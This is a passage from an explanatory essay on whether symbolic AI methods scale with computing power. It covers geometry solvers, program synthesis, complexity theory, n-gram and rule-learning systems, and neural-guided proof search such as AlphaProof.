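Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wenjun published in 1978, is the closest example in this field of an old symbolic design rerun on modern machines. It turns the figure into polynomial equations and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. It solves 15 of the 30 problems in the modern test on its own and 21 when combined with AlphaGeometry's engine, which is more than an average bronze medallist solves.

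*Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent hybrid, in which a language model with 7 billion weights, trained on 100,000 artificial problems, proposes points. It did slightly better than a version of AlphaGeometry trained on 20 million problems, which solved 21. It did worse than HAGeo's faster engine with random points.

### Harder problems and more attempts

The set of 30 problems is small and fairly easy by olympiad standards. To find where the methods stop working, Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. They tested both random points and HAGeo's heuristics with 2,048 attempts per problem, then with 8,192.

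| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 | Random, 8,192 | HAGeo, 2,048 | HAGeo, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 128 | 141 | 149 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 87 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 218 | 263 | 287 |

With four times as many attempts, HAGeo's heuristics solved 24 more problems and random points solved 14 more. Even if HAGeo solved another 24 with each further fourfold increase, it would need about a thousand times as many attempts to solve the remaining 122, and probably more because those problems are harder. Better guesses helped more than extra attempts did, since HAGeo solved 45 more problems with 2,048 attempts than random points did with 8,192.

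A simple model shows why the hard problems are difficult to solve by making more attempts. Suppose each attempt picks 6 points out of 50 candidates. If the proof needs three particular points, about one attempt in 1,000 will include them all, and 2,048 attempts will probably be enough. If it needs four, the odds fall to about one in 15,000, and even 8,192 attempts will usually fail. If it needs five, they fall to about one in 350,000. The same combinatorial explosion occurs even in this field, where symbolic search does unusually well.

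AlphaGeometry ran with its own slower engine and a reduced search, so its result in the table depends on both how well its neural network chose points and how many choices it could test. Its poor result therefore doesn't show that the network chose points worse than chance. AlphaGeometry2, which has both a fast engine and better language models, solved all of the original 30 problems.

Search also matters in AlphaGeometry2. With only the most likely suggestion from its language models, the system solves 2 of the 26 problems that need extra points added to the diagram. With 32 varied suggestions, it solves 9. The full system searches much more widely and solves 42 of a larger set of 50 problems. But Chervonyi and colleagues found that when the system ran only one search, widening it beyond a certain size solved no more problems.

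Six of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve could not be written in its formal language because they involved inequalities or a variable number of points. More computing power cannot help with a problem the program cannot represent. McCarthy had made a similar argument about MYCIN, which had no way to represent time.

### A proposed scaling law for writing programs

Some symbolic systems write short programs from examples. A user supplies a few inputs and their desired outputs, and the system searches for a program that turns each input into its output. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so the system tries to rule out many at once.

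Suppose a program has two steps, each of which adds 1, adds 2, doubles the number or multiplies it by 4. That makes 16 possible programs. The user wants one that turns 1 into 6 and 2 into 10. For the first example, the system can start by tracking only whether each number is odd or even. Since 6 is even, this rules out the 4 programs that turn 1 into an odd number. If the system tracks the remainder after division by 4 instead, only two programs are left: "multiply by 4, then add 2" and "add 2, then double". The second example rules out "add 2, then double", which turns 2 into 8.

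Tracking more detail leaves fewer programs to test, but the tracking takes longer, and past some point it takes more time than it saves. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Presynthesis*, do most of this work in advance. Their system builds a large table of how every operation affects the tracked properties for every expected kind of input. It can then look up which programs are still possible.

Under a proposed "scaling law" for this kind of search, modelled on the one for neural networks, finer detail should keep making the search faster, provided there is enough compute. In a test on database queries with four levels of detail, the total time without the advance work fell and then rose again as detail increased. With the advance work, the time kept falling, and at the finest level the search was 6.3 times as fast as with no tracking.

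The time and storage that the tables required grew much faster than the benefit. At the coarsest level, the tables took about a second to build and 9 megabytes to store. At the finest, they took 12 hours and 68 gigabytes. The system has to build them only once, so a service that answers many requests can spread the build time across them.

The advance work mainly made the system faster. It cut the median time from 9.3 seconds to a hundredth of a second, which matters a great deal to a user. But it hardly widened the range of problems the system could handle. The finished system solved 2,604 test problems, and a version without the advance work solved 2,587. In tests on text, going from the second level of detail to the third cut the average time by only 12%, while preparation took 55 times as long.

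It is too early to call this a scaling law in the sense used for language models. Four levels of detail are too few to fit a curve that predicts the next one, and Dong and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. The levels are also properties that people chose, such as the number of rows in a table or the type of data in a column. Compute cannot extend this kind of search indefinitely without more human knowledge, because someone has to think of each new property.

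### Expressive languages and slow reasoning

Some of the best-known arguments against symbolic AI come from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. In the mid-1980s Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued that designing a language for representing knowledge involves a trade-off between what the language can express and how quickly a program can reason in it.

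A database that contains only plain facts can answer simple questions quickly. If the language also allows statements such as "the patient has either measles or rubella", a program may have to consider every combination of alternatives, and the problem becomes at least as hard as SAT. If it allows unrestricted statements about "every" and "some", no program can settle in every case whether one statement follows from others. Levesque and Brachman described a simple language in which a program could quickly tell whether one description was a special case of another. Adding a single operator, which could turn "child" into "child who is a doctor", made this problem intractable in the worst case.

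Cyc and the large knowledge graphs sit at opposite ends of this trade-off.

Later researchers tried to specify how slow reasoning had to be. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed number above zero. A stronger version holds that any method's advantage over trying every combination disappears as constraints are allowed to involve more variables. The evidence for both was that nobody had done better. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, noted that all known approaches still took exponential time in the worst case, and that their advantage over brute force shrank as the constraints grew longer.

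### The refutation of October 2026

Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, that solves 3-SAT in fewer steps than they allow. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, apart from a smaller factor, the number of steps is at most 2 raised to a power that grows like

*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*).

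The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* works. Anthropic independently found a similar result. According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model discovered the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both algorithms can also count the solutions.

When each extra variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor, a thousandfold increase in compute always lets a solver handle the same number of additional variables. With the new algorithms, that number eventually increases as problems grow. These hypotheses can therefore no longer support the argument that logical reasoning must slow by a fixed factor with every added variable. Researchers also can no longer use them to show that many other problems are hard, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another.

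Levesque and Brachman's argument still holds because it relied on older results. No one knows whether any method can solve SAT in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, which is the P versus NP question. The limit on languages with unrestricted "every" and "some" is a theorem from the 1930s, and no algorithm for SAT can change it. Lighthill's argument also still holds, because he based it on how programs behaved in 1973.

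The new algorithms will not make any existing program faster. Leaving out constants, the fraction in the formula is still about 0.97 for a million variables. It falls to 0.13 only at 2^10,000 variables, and the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider, one of the three researchers who compared old and new solvers, worked out from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm tries every combination, saving no work, unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. A clause is a single constraint.

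Researchers have discussed whether some version could help in practice. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat CDCL. CDCL has no comparable guarantee and takes exponential time in the worst case. It succeeds because engineering problems usually have structure that makes the worst case rare. However, Fichte and colleagues note that nobody has a good theoretical explanation of how solvers behave in practice.

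Worst-case theory was always weak evidence about which symbolic programs would be useful. SAT solvers became far more useful while most theorists believed the hypothesis, and refuting it has not made them faster.

### Exact rules and answers a program can check

Symbolic search improved with computing power in these fields partly because their rules are exact and complete. A chess program can generate every legal move, and a geometry engine's rules about circles have no exceptions, unlike Cyc's rules about people.

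A program can also check the results of its search without human help. It can determine who won a game, substitute values into a set of constraints, verify each step of a proof or run a short program on the user's examples. A bad guess then wastes only computing time. This made random points so effective in geometry, where the engine discarded thousands of useless attempts and kept the one that led to a proof. Automatic checking also lets developers improve a program by trial and error, as Stockfish's developers did with millions of test games.

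Few expert systems had such a check. When MYCIN identified an organism, a physician had to judge whether it was right. When Cyc concludes that a parent is smiling, it has no way to test whether the rules behind the conclusion fit that parent. A longer search would produce more conclusions, but they could be no more reliable than the assertions Cyc started from.

Even in geometry, someone has to put the problem into symbols before the search can begin. Duan and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to translate olympiad problems into their formal language. It produced a usable translation for only about half of them, and fewer than a fifth passed a numerical check without correction, so the team revised many of the rest by hand. These were short problems about points, lines and circles, which mathematicians had already defined precisely.

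## Is the dividing line between neural and symbolic, or between learned and hand-written?

Chess programs and SAT solvers improved with faster hardware in fields where people had already written down exact rules. No comparable set of rules exists for language, yet some non-neural programs kept improving at it for decades as they received more text. These programs learned from examples rather than relying on hand-written rules. Perhaps the methods that scaled were those that learn, whether neural or not. Moravec saw a similar pattern, with trainable programs overtaking hand-crafted ones on faster machines. If learning made the difference, a symbolic program that learned its own rules should have scaled too.

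### Counting words instead of writing grammar

In the 1970s, most speech researchers tried to encode what linguists knew about sounds and grammar as rules, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM looked for the most probable sentence instead. IBM later applied the same idea to translation, using a formula that Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, give as

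Pr(*y* | *x*) ∝ Pr(*y*) × Pr(*x* | *y*)

When a program translates French into English, *x* is the French sentence and *y* is a possible English translation. The first factor, the language model, measures how likely *y* is as a piece of English, and it can be estimated from any English text. The second factor measures how well *y* accounts for *x*, and estimating it requires French sentences with known English translations, which are scarce.

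IBM's language models counted short sequences of words, called n-grams. If "born in" occurs 2,000 times in a text and "born in Paris" 100 times, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 5% after "born in". Jelinek championed these models, but his favourite adjective for them was "moronic", according to Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010). The models worked well enough to change some researchers' minds. The computer scientist Eugene Charniak said in Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011) that he and many others had taken a "false track" in believing that computational linguistics rested on logic.

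### A billion words for "then" and "than"

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, measured how much simple learners improved with more text. The task, taken from grammar checking, was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text contains the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand. They trained four learners on up to a billion words, a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this task.

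The simplest learner stored only the word before and the word after. Another was the perceptron, which has a single layer of weights and so counts as a very small neural network. All four learners improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, and none had levelled off at a billion words.

| Words of training text | Correct on then/than | Correct on among/between |
|---|---|---|
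| 1 million | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| 1 billion | 98.8% | 90.2% |

On average, each tenfold increase in text removed 31% of the mistakes on the first pair and 19% on the second. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers put more effort into collecting data and less into comparing learners on small collections.

The extra text helped only because its labels were correct. In another experiment, Banko and Brill trained a group of classifiers on a million words, had them label more text, and retrained them on the examples where they all agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose to 97.2% with 100 million extra words, but with 500 million it fell to 95.9%, below where it had started. NELL's accuracy declined in much the same way as it trained on its own errors.

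### Two trillion words at Google

*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes a much larger n-gram model, the one behind the Google translation system that Dean recalled. It used counts of up to 300 billion n-grams from two trillion words of text. When a sequence was missing from the table, the program used a shorter one and applied a fixed penalty, a method the team called Stupid Backoff. With enough text, this crude method performed nearly as well as the best one known.

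Two years later, *Distributed Language Models* (Brants and Xu, 2009) reported that translation quality still rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the text, even at two trillion words. Developers had a usable scaling law for a table of word counts more than a decade before Kaplan's group published theirs for neural networks. As in chess, each further gain of the same size took at least twice the resources of the last.

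Hand-made linguistic knowledge became less useful as the amount of text grew. Saphra and colleagues recall that researchers often improved translation by adding grammatical structure when they had little data. Google tested such ideas at full scale, but the final version of its statistical system was still a "phrase-based lookup table". This is good evidence that the dividing line is between learned and hand-written, because none of the systems compared was a neural network.

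### Where counting runs out

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences. Google's table had one entry for every trillion of them. Most are nonsense, but people constantly write sensible ones that nobody has written before.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this by allowing sequences of any length. Their program finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that occurs in its collection and counts what follows it there. The full collection has five trillion tokens. Indexing 1.4 trillion of them took about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores and no graphics processors, so counting needs far less computing power than training a network.

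In a test with 360 billion tokens, a program predicted the next token correctly 29% of the time using sequences of up to five tokens, and 47% of the time using sequences of any length. It was right more than 75% of the time when it could match at least 15 preceding tokens, but it could typically match only six.

The counts also improved the predictions of neural language models. Liu and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among five equally likely tokens. Llama-2 had a perplexity of 5.30 with 13 billion weights and 4.59 with 70 billion. Mixing in counts from 1.8 trillion tokens lowered the smaller model's perplexity to 4.41. The benefit grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text counted.

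But the benefit was much smaller on new writing. For the 13-billion-weight model, the counts closed 23% of the gap to perfect prediction on the main test, but at most 6% on Wikipedia articles written after the collection ended. Adding a learned program that determined when to use the counts raised this to between 3% and 20%, depending on the month. In early trials of writing text, the counts sometimes produced completely irrelevant tokens, which sent the passage off course. Liu and colleagues couldn't calculate a perplexity for the counts alone, because the counts give many tokens a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite.

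### What a network does with an unseen sequence

Suppose a training text contains "cat chased the" ten times, and "mouse" comes next in eight of them. A table of counts gives "mouse" a probability of 0.8. If "kitten chased the" never occurs, the program has to drop the first word and look up "chased the". "Mouse" follows that phrase 12 times out of 100, so its probability is 0.12. The program would give "mouse" the same probability after "truck chased the" if that phrase never occurred either, because it would drop the word that makes "mouse" less likely.

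A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. Imagine that earlier training has produced these:

- cat: 0.9, 0.8
- kitten: 0.8, 0.7
- truck: −0.7, 0.2

"Cat" and "kitten" have similar numbers because they occur in similar sentences, such as "she fed the cat" and "she fed the kitten". To score "mouse" as the next word, this simplified network multiplies the two numbers by two weights, adds the results, and converts the total to a probability with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−*x*). Both weights start at zero, so every word gives 0.5 at first.

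The network now trains once on "cat chased the mouse". With −ln *p* as the error and a step size of 1, each weight rises by the miss, 0.5, times the incoming number. The weights become 0.45 and 0.40. The probability of "mouse" rises to 0.67 after "cat", but it also rises to 0.65 after "kitten" and falls to 0.44 after "truck". This one example changes the prediction for a sentence the network was not trained on, whereas in a table of counts it would change only the entries for sequences it contains.

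Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much this helps. They trained a neural network and a statistical system on the same English–Spanish translations. The statistical system learned a table of phrases with their likely translations and used an n-gram model to choose fluent Spanish. They also tested this system with a larger n-gram model built from two billion words. The scores below are on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) reproduce them in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*.

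| English words in the translated text | Phrase table | Phrase table with large n-gram model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 million | 22.2 | 26.9 | 18.2 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

With little data the network was useless, but it overtook the basic phrase table at about 15 million words. This fits Hinton's concession that other learning methods did better on the modest data sets of the 1990s. The phrase table was still improving too. When the data last quadrupled, it gained 1.7 points and the network gained 1.9. At that rate, the phrase table would have needed about eight times as much translated text to reach the network's score.

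The network's way of generalising also produced a new kind of mistake. When Koehn and Knowles trained a network on translations of the Koran and gave it the German for "Look around you", it wrote "Take heed of your own souls." The statistical system tends to leave words untranslated when it has no entry for them, so readers can see that it has failed.

### Programs that learn readable rules

Tables of counts are explicit, but they do no reasoning. A fairer test of symbolic learning needs a program that learns if-then rules like MYCIN's. The simplest kind learns a decision tree:

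1. For every available yes-or-no question, the program splits the examples by their answers and measures how well this separates the categories.
2. It keeps the question that separates them best.
3. It repeats the process within each group, until nearly all the examples in a group belong to one category or too few are left.

Each path through the finished tree is a rule, such as "if the stain is gram-positive and the organism grows in chains, it is streptococcus". The method is fast because the program never goes back to change a question, but it can miss questions that matter only in combination.

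In the symmetry task from 1986, 8 of the 64 possible rows of six on-off inputs are symmetrical. Whether the first input is on or off, 4 of the 32 remaining rows are symmetrical. The same is true for every other input, so no single input looks like a better first question than any other, even though comparing three pairs of inputs is enough to tell whether a row is symmetrical.

A standard decision tree tests the properties of one case at a time, so it can't express the rule "a parent's sister is an aunt", which relates three people. Inductive logic programming (ILP), which researchers have studied since the 1980s, can learn such rules. The user gives the program background knowledge, along with positive and negative examples of the relation it should learn.

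Suppose the relation is "B is the second item of list A". The background knowledge includes *head*, the first item of a list, and *tail*, the list without its first item. The right rule is:

B is the second item of A if C is the tail of A and B is the head of C.

Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, describe how an ILP system called Popper would look for it:

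1. Popper generates a small hypothesis, which is a rule or set of rules.
2. It tests the hypothesis on the examples.
3. If the hypothesis covers some positive examples and no negative ones, Popper saves it and looks for a combination of saved hypotheses that covers all the positive examples.
4. If the hypothesis covers no positive examples, adding conditions to it can't help. Popper therefore excludes every hypothesis that consists of this one plus extra conditions.
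5. It generates another hypothesis from what is left, moving to larger ones when the small ones run out.

Even for a toy problem with eight background relations, and at most four conditions and four variables per rule, Cropper and colleagues count at least 3,183,545 possible rules. A hypothesis can be any set of these rules, so there are at least 2^3,183,545 hypotheses.

### Why gradients matter

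Suppose Popper tests the rule "B is the second item of A if C is the tail of A and B is the head of A". This rule returns the first item, so it is wrong for every list whose first two items differ. Changing the last letter from A to C makes it right for every list. The rule can't be improved gradually from one version to the other, because a letter can't be partly changed, and the failed test doesn't show which letter to change. *Set-like operations on propositional logic programs* (2026) describes the search space of ILP as "typically large and poorly structured".

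A network's weights can change by tiny amounts, so backpropagation can calculate a gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each weight. One forward pass and one backward pass give a direction of improvement for all 60 million of AlexNet's weights, using about as much computation as three forward passes. Finding the same directions by changing one weight at a time would take 60 million forward passes, or about 20 million times as much computation. A larger network also gets more directions from each example, while the computation grows only in proportion to the network's size.

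Popper's constraints partly make up for the missing gradient. A single failed test can exclude an enormous number of hypotheses, just as a contradiction lets a modern SAT solver skip millions of combinations. But unlike a gradient, a constraint only rules hypotheses out and doesn't indicate which to try next.

Noise weakens even that, because a learner that requires perfect agreement with the examples will reject the correct rule and many similar ones if an example is mislabelled. Newer systems, such as FastLAS2, the learner used in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026), instead attach a penalty to each example and look for the hypothesis with the lowest total score.

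Suppose a learner scores each rule by adding its number of conditions to the penalties for the examples it gets wrong, and prefers the lowest score. If each penalty is 1, a rule with three conditions that misses two examples scores 5. Adding eight conditions to handle those two examples raises the score to 11, so the learner keeps the short rule and treats the two examples as noise. If each penalty is 10, the short rule scores 23 and the learner picks the longer one. Someone has to choose the penalties, and a single failure no longer proves that a rule is wrong, so the learner can exclude fewer rules.

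According to *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025), many ILP systems also can't use real numbers, such as measurements, unless someone first divides them into ranges, although FastLAS can.

### How far rule learners have got

Cropper and colleagues tested Popper on 419 tasks, including learning the rules of games from recorded play, predicting properties of drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and working out how one list of numbers turns into another. Rules could have up to ten conditions and six variables. Each run could use one processor core for up to an hour, and Popper often ran out of time. It took nearly six minutes to learn how the score changes in rock, paper, scissors.

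The team then added a preliminary step, called Shrinker, which spends ten seconds removing rules that no optimal hypothesis could contain, such as those that require a number to be both odd and even. Shrinker made learning faster on 178 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and slightly slower on 18. When the team allowed longer runs, Shrinker cut the time for one game from ten hours to 33 seconds.

Giving Shrinker 100 seconds instead of ten made learning faster on 26 tasks and slower on 27, so ten times the computation did not help overall. These results resemble those for geometry and SAT solving, where a better way of narrowing the search helped far more than extra computing time. There is little theoretical reason to expect otherwise in the worst case. For instance, *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) reports that one class of rule-learning problems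 is at least NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as SAT.

*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (Rovai, 2026) comes closest to providing a scaling curve. Rovai's program proposes equations such as *x* + 0 = *x*, checks them on random values, and keeps those that pass a filter. Over 592 short runs, the number of equations kept grew roughly as *t*^*b*, where *t* is the number of steps. The exponent *b* averaged 0.71 for arithmetic and 0.36 for operations on lists, so doubling the number of steps produced about 64% more equations in arithmetic and 28% more for lists.

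Developers could not use these curves to plan, as they can with the curves for language models, because results in one field did not predict results in another. Settings that produced fast growth in arithmetic almost stopped it for lists. Rovai also counted equations without measuring whether they improved the program's performance on any task, and a large set of true equations may be no more useful than a small, well-chosen one.

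Decision trees handle large collections of data much more easily, and programs that combine hundreds of trees work well on tables of measurements. But these programs lose most of what made the rules attractive, because nobody would read hundreds of trees as an explanation. Rovai, for example, used 200 trees to predict growth from five settings of the program.

### The hand-made parts of a neural network

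One objection is that the line between learned and hand-written is not sharp, because people design networks too. Brooks made this point about convolution and labels. Attention, the transformer's method of comparing tokens, is another example. Koehn and Knowles explain that it entered neural translation as a way to align each output word with input words, as older statistical systems did explicitly. Developers also choose the training text, and Patel and Han found that better text had helped even more than better training recipes.

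The reply is the same as for convolution. A designer writes the formula for attention once, while Cyc's team had to write every assertion and correct any mistakes by hand. A trained network can also use a hand-designed part in ways its designers did not intend. Koehn and Knowles found that attention sometimes differed dramatically from word alignment, and suggested that a network translating a verb may also draw on the verb's subject.

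This reply is weaker when applied to data, since people also wrote the text that language models learn from. But they wrote it for other people to read, so developers didn't have to commission it or translate it into logic.

Rule learners depend on hand-made choices at least as much as networks do. A person has to supply *head* and *tail* before Popper can learn about second items. For historical reasons, Popper also does not allow a variable to appear twice within one condition. In one board game, Shrinker removed a rule as redundant, but the equivalent rule that should have replaced it broke this restriction, so Popper could learn neither. This problem was the main reason accuracy fell on 24 of the 419 tasks. A small restriction on the form of rules can make the right answer impossible to learn, whereas a poor choice of architecture usually makes a network less efficient.

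### Which programs were short of data?

The claim that both camps lacked data fits programs that learn from examples, including both n-gram models and neural networks, but not expert systems such as MYCIN. Those systems could not learn from text or cases, and they had too little encoded knowledge.

The claim doesn't fit ILP very well either. Shrinker cut Popper's running time by hours without any additional examples, which suggests that the search was the main obstacle on those tasks. More examples can help a rule learner reject bad rules, but they also make each rule slower to test, and they don't guide the search.

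A program therefore had to learn to benefit from the growth of digital text, but learning was not enough. The prediction that symbolic programs would scale if they learned their own rules has held for programs that count words, which do no reasoning, but has so far failed for programs that learn readable rules. A builder of expert systems in 1990 with unlimited text and a supercomputer would still have needed a good way to search for rules. Even current ILP systems can spend hours searching for rules with ten conditions.

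## When a neural network writes the rules, programs or proofs, is that symbolic AI at scale?

Rule learners such as Popper search slowly because a failed test gives little guidance on what to try next. A neural network trained on existing rules, programs or proofs can make better guesses, and an exact program can then run or check each one. The result is symbolic, but the guesses come from trained weights. People who disagree about symbolic AI have drawn opposite lessons from this combination's success.

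### One proof, step by step

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers, *m* and *n*, is even. Lean's library defines an even number as some number added to itself. A search might go like this:

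1. The network proposes naming the number that makes *m* even. Lean accepts the step and adds *m* = *a* + *a* to the known facts.
2. The network does the same for *n*, which gives *n* = *b* + *b*.
3. The network now has to name the number that makes *m* + *n* even, and it proposes *a*. Lean accepts this too, but the remaining goal is *m* + *n* = *a* + *a*, which is usually false.
4. The search backs up and tries *a* + *b*. The remaining goal is *m* + *n* = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*), which one of Lean's arithmetic procedures proves from the known facts.
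5. The kernel checks the whole proof, and training makes the successful steps more likely next time.

Lean can check whether a step is allowed, but not whether it helps. According to Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, AlphaProof uses a network to predict how successful each next step will be, and these predictions guide a search further ahead. The method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

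Lean is also strict about how a step is written. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) shows the start of a proof that no fraction squared equals 2. In it, Lean rejects a line meant to establish that the numerator and denominator share no factor, although this is true of any fraction in lowest terms.

People had written too few Lean proofs to train a network well. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that a language model translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from every proof Lean verified. A mistranslated problem did little harm, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still useful for training.

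For the 2024 olympiad, people translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, though some took up to three days. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

Lean therefore supplies training data as well as a final check. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) used the results of Lean's checks directly as the training reward. Lean can check any number of examples at little cost, unlike the people who labelled ImageNet.

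### Searching for a program

FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023, looks for short programs that construct mathematical objects. One of its problems was to choose as many points as possible, with no three on a line, from a grid with three positions in each of eight dimensions (3⁸ = 6,561 points). A line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the opposite side.

People wrote a fixed loop that takes the points in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line. A language model writes only the function that sets the priorities:

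1. FunSearch gives the language model some of the best functions found so far.
2. The model writes a new one.
3. The computer runs the loop with the new function and counts the points it keeps.
4. FunSearch stores the function with its score and repeats the process.

A function that takes the points in counting order, from 00000000 to 22222222, keeps the 2⁸ = 256 points that contain no 2. FunSearch found a function that keeps 512, beating the previous record of 496.

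The language model's weights never change during this search, so all the progress is in the growing collection of programs. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, applies the idea to longer programs. Shurui Liu observes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that such systems work best when the objective is a number that a program can compute.

An unfinished proof has no such score. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a later DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, that uses language models to judge unfinished work instead. The system keeps a population of proof sketches with gaps. Some language models revise the sketches using Lean's error messages, and can pass individual gaps to AlphaProof. Others rank the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system revises the higher-ranked ones more often. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps and passes the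 final check.

### A scaling law for formulas

Symbolic regression looks for a formula that fits a table of numbers. Given 1 → 3, 2 → 6 and 3 → 11, it should return *x*² + 2. This is one of the few symbolic tasks with a published scaling curve.

Otte, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression*, trained transformers with 6.5 to 93 million weights on artificial tables of 64 points each. For each test table, the network proposed 128 formulas, and a program kept the one that fitted best. The share of formulas recovered exactly rose from about 3% to 60% as training compute increased about a thousandfold, roughly following a power law. If the trend continued, the share would reach 80% at 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 7,600 times the compute used to train AlexNet.

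The system that scales here is a transformer, and the symbolic part only calculates how well each formula fits. The test was fairly easy. The formulas had at most two variables and small whole-number constants. They came from the same 100,000 basic forms as the training examples, with new constants and data. The curve therefore measures how well a network recognises forms it may have seen before, and is only weak evidence of whether it can discover new ones.

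### Major theorems checked by computer

In 2026 this combination moved from contest problems to some of the best-known questions in mathematics. Apart from the October result, the dates and sizes below come from Shurui Liu.

| 2026 | Result found with AI | Computer check |
|---|---|---|
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, on when polynomial maps can be reversed, in three or more dimensions | Isabelle, another proof checker |
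| August | Ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science | Lean proofs of all ten |
| September | Equations of fluid flow with an outside force can break down in finite time | About 230,000 lines of Lean |
| October | Refutation of the exponential time hypothesis | Lean proof |
| November | Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | About 17 million lines of Lean |

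Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the proof's Lean code. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

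A person could in principle read these 17 million lines, but at one line a second, eight hours a day, it would take about 590 days. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the argument for the classical case, but it still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Lenat and Marcus valued symbolic reasoning because people could inspect every step. Here people can inspect any step they choose, but so far they rely on a program to check all of them.

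Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a shorter version of the proof. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 as many as the original. The number of lines a network writes is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge they contain.

### Knowledge bases written by language models

A machine that writes millions of lines of correct logic has largely removed the knowledge acquisition bottleneck in mathematics, because the proof checker Lean rejects any proof that contains an error. No such check exists for common knowledge, so the accuracy of what the machine writes matters more there.

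In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), Peter West and colleagues had GPT-3 write 6.5 million statements about everyday events, such as what a person is likely to want afterwards. Human judges accepted about 79% of a sample, compared with about 87% for a similar collection written by people. A second network, trained on human judgements, then filtered out doubtful statements, leaving 2.5 million, of which judges accepted about 96%.

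At Cyc's average rate, writing 2.5 million assertions would take about 170 person-years. But Cyc's assertions are written in logic, while these statements are short English phrases that an inference engine can't readily combine. Errors also accumulate in a chain of reasoning. If each statement is right 96% of the time and mistakes are independent, an argument that uses ten statements will have all of them right about 66% of the time. If each statement is right 79% of the time, that drops to about 9%.

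Translating English into logic, which Cyc could not do, now works well in some fields. Gemini translated about 500 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers into Lean for the AlphaProof Nexus project. People reviewed the 44 that the system resolved and found no mistranslations. But these statements are unusually simple, and nobody reviewed the rest as carefully.

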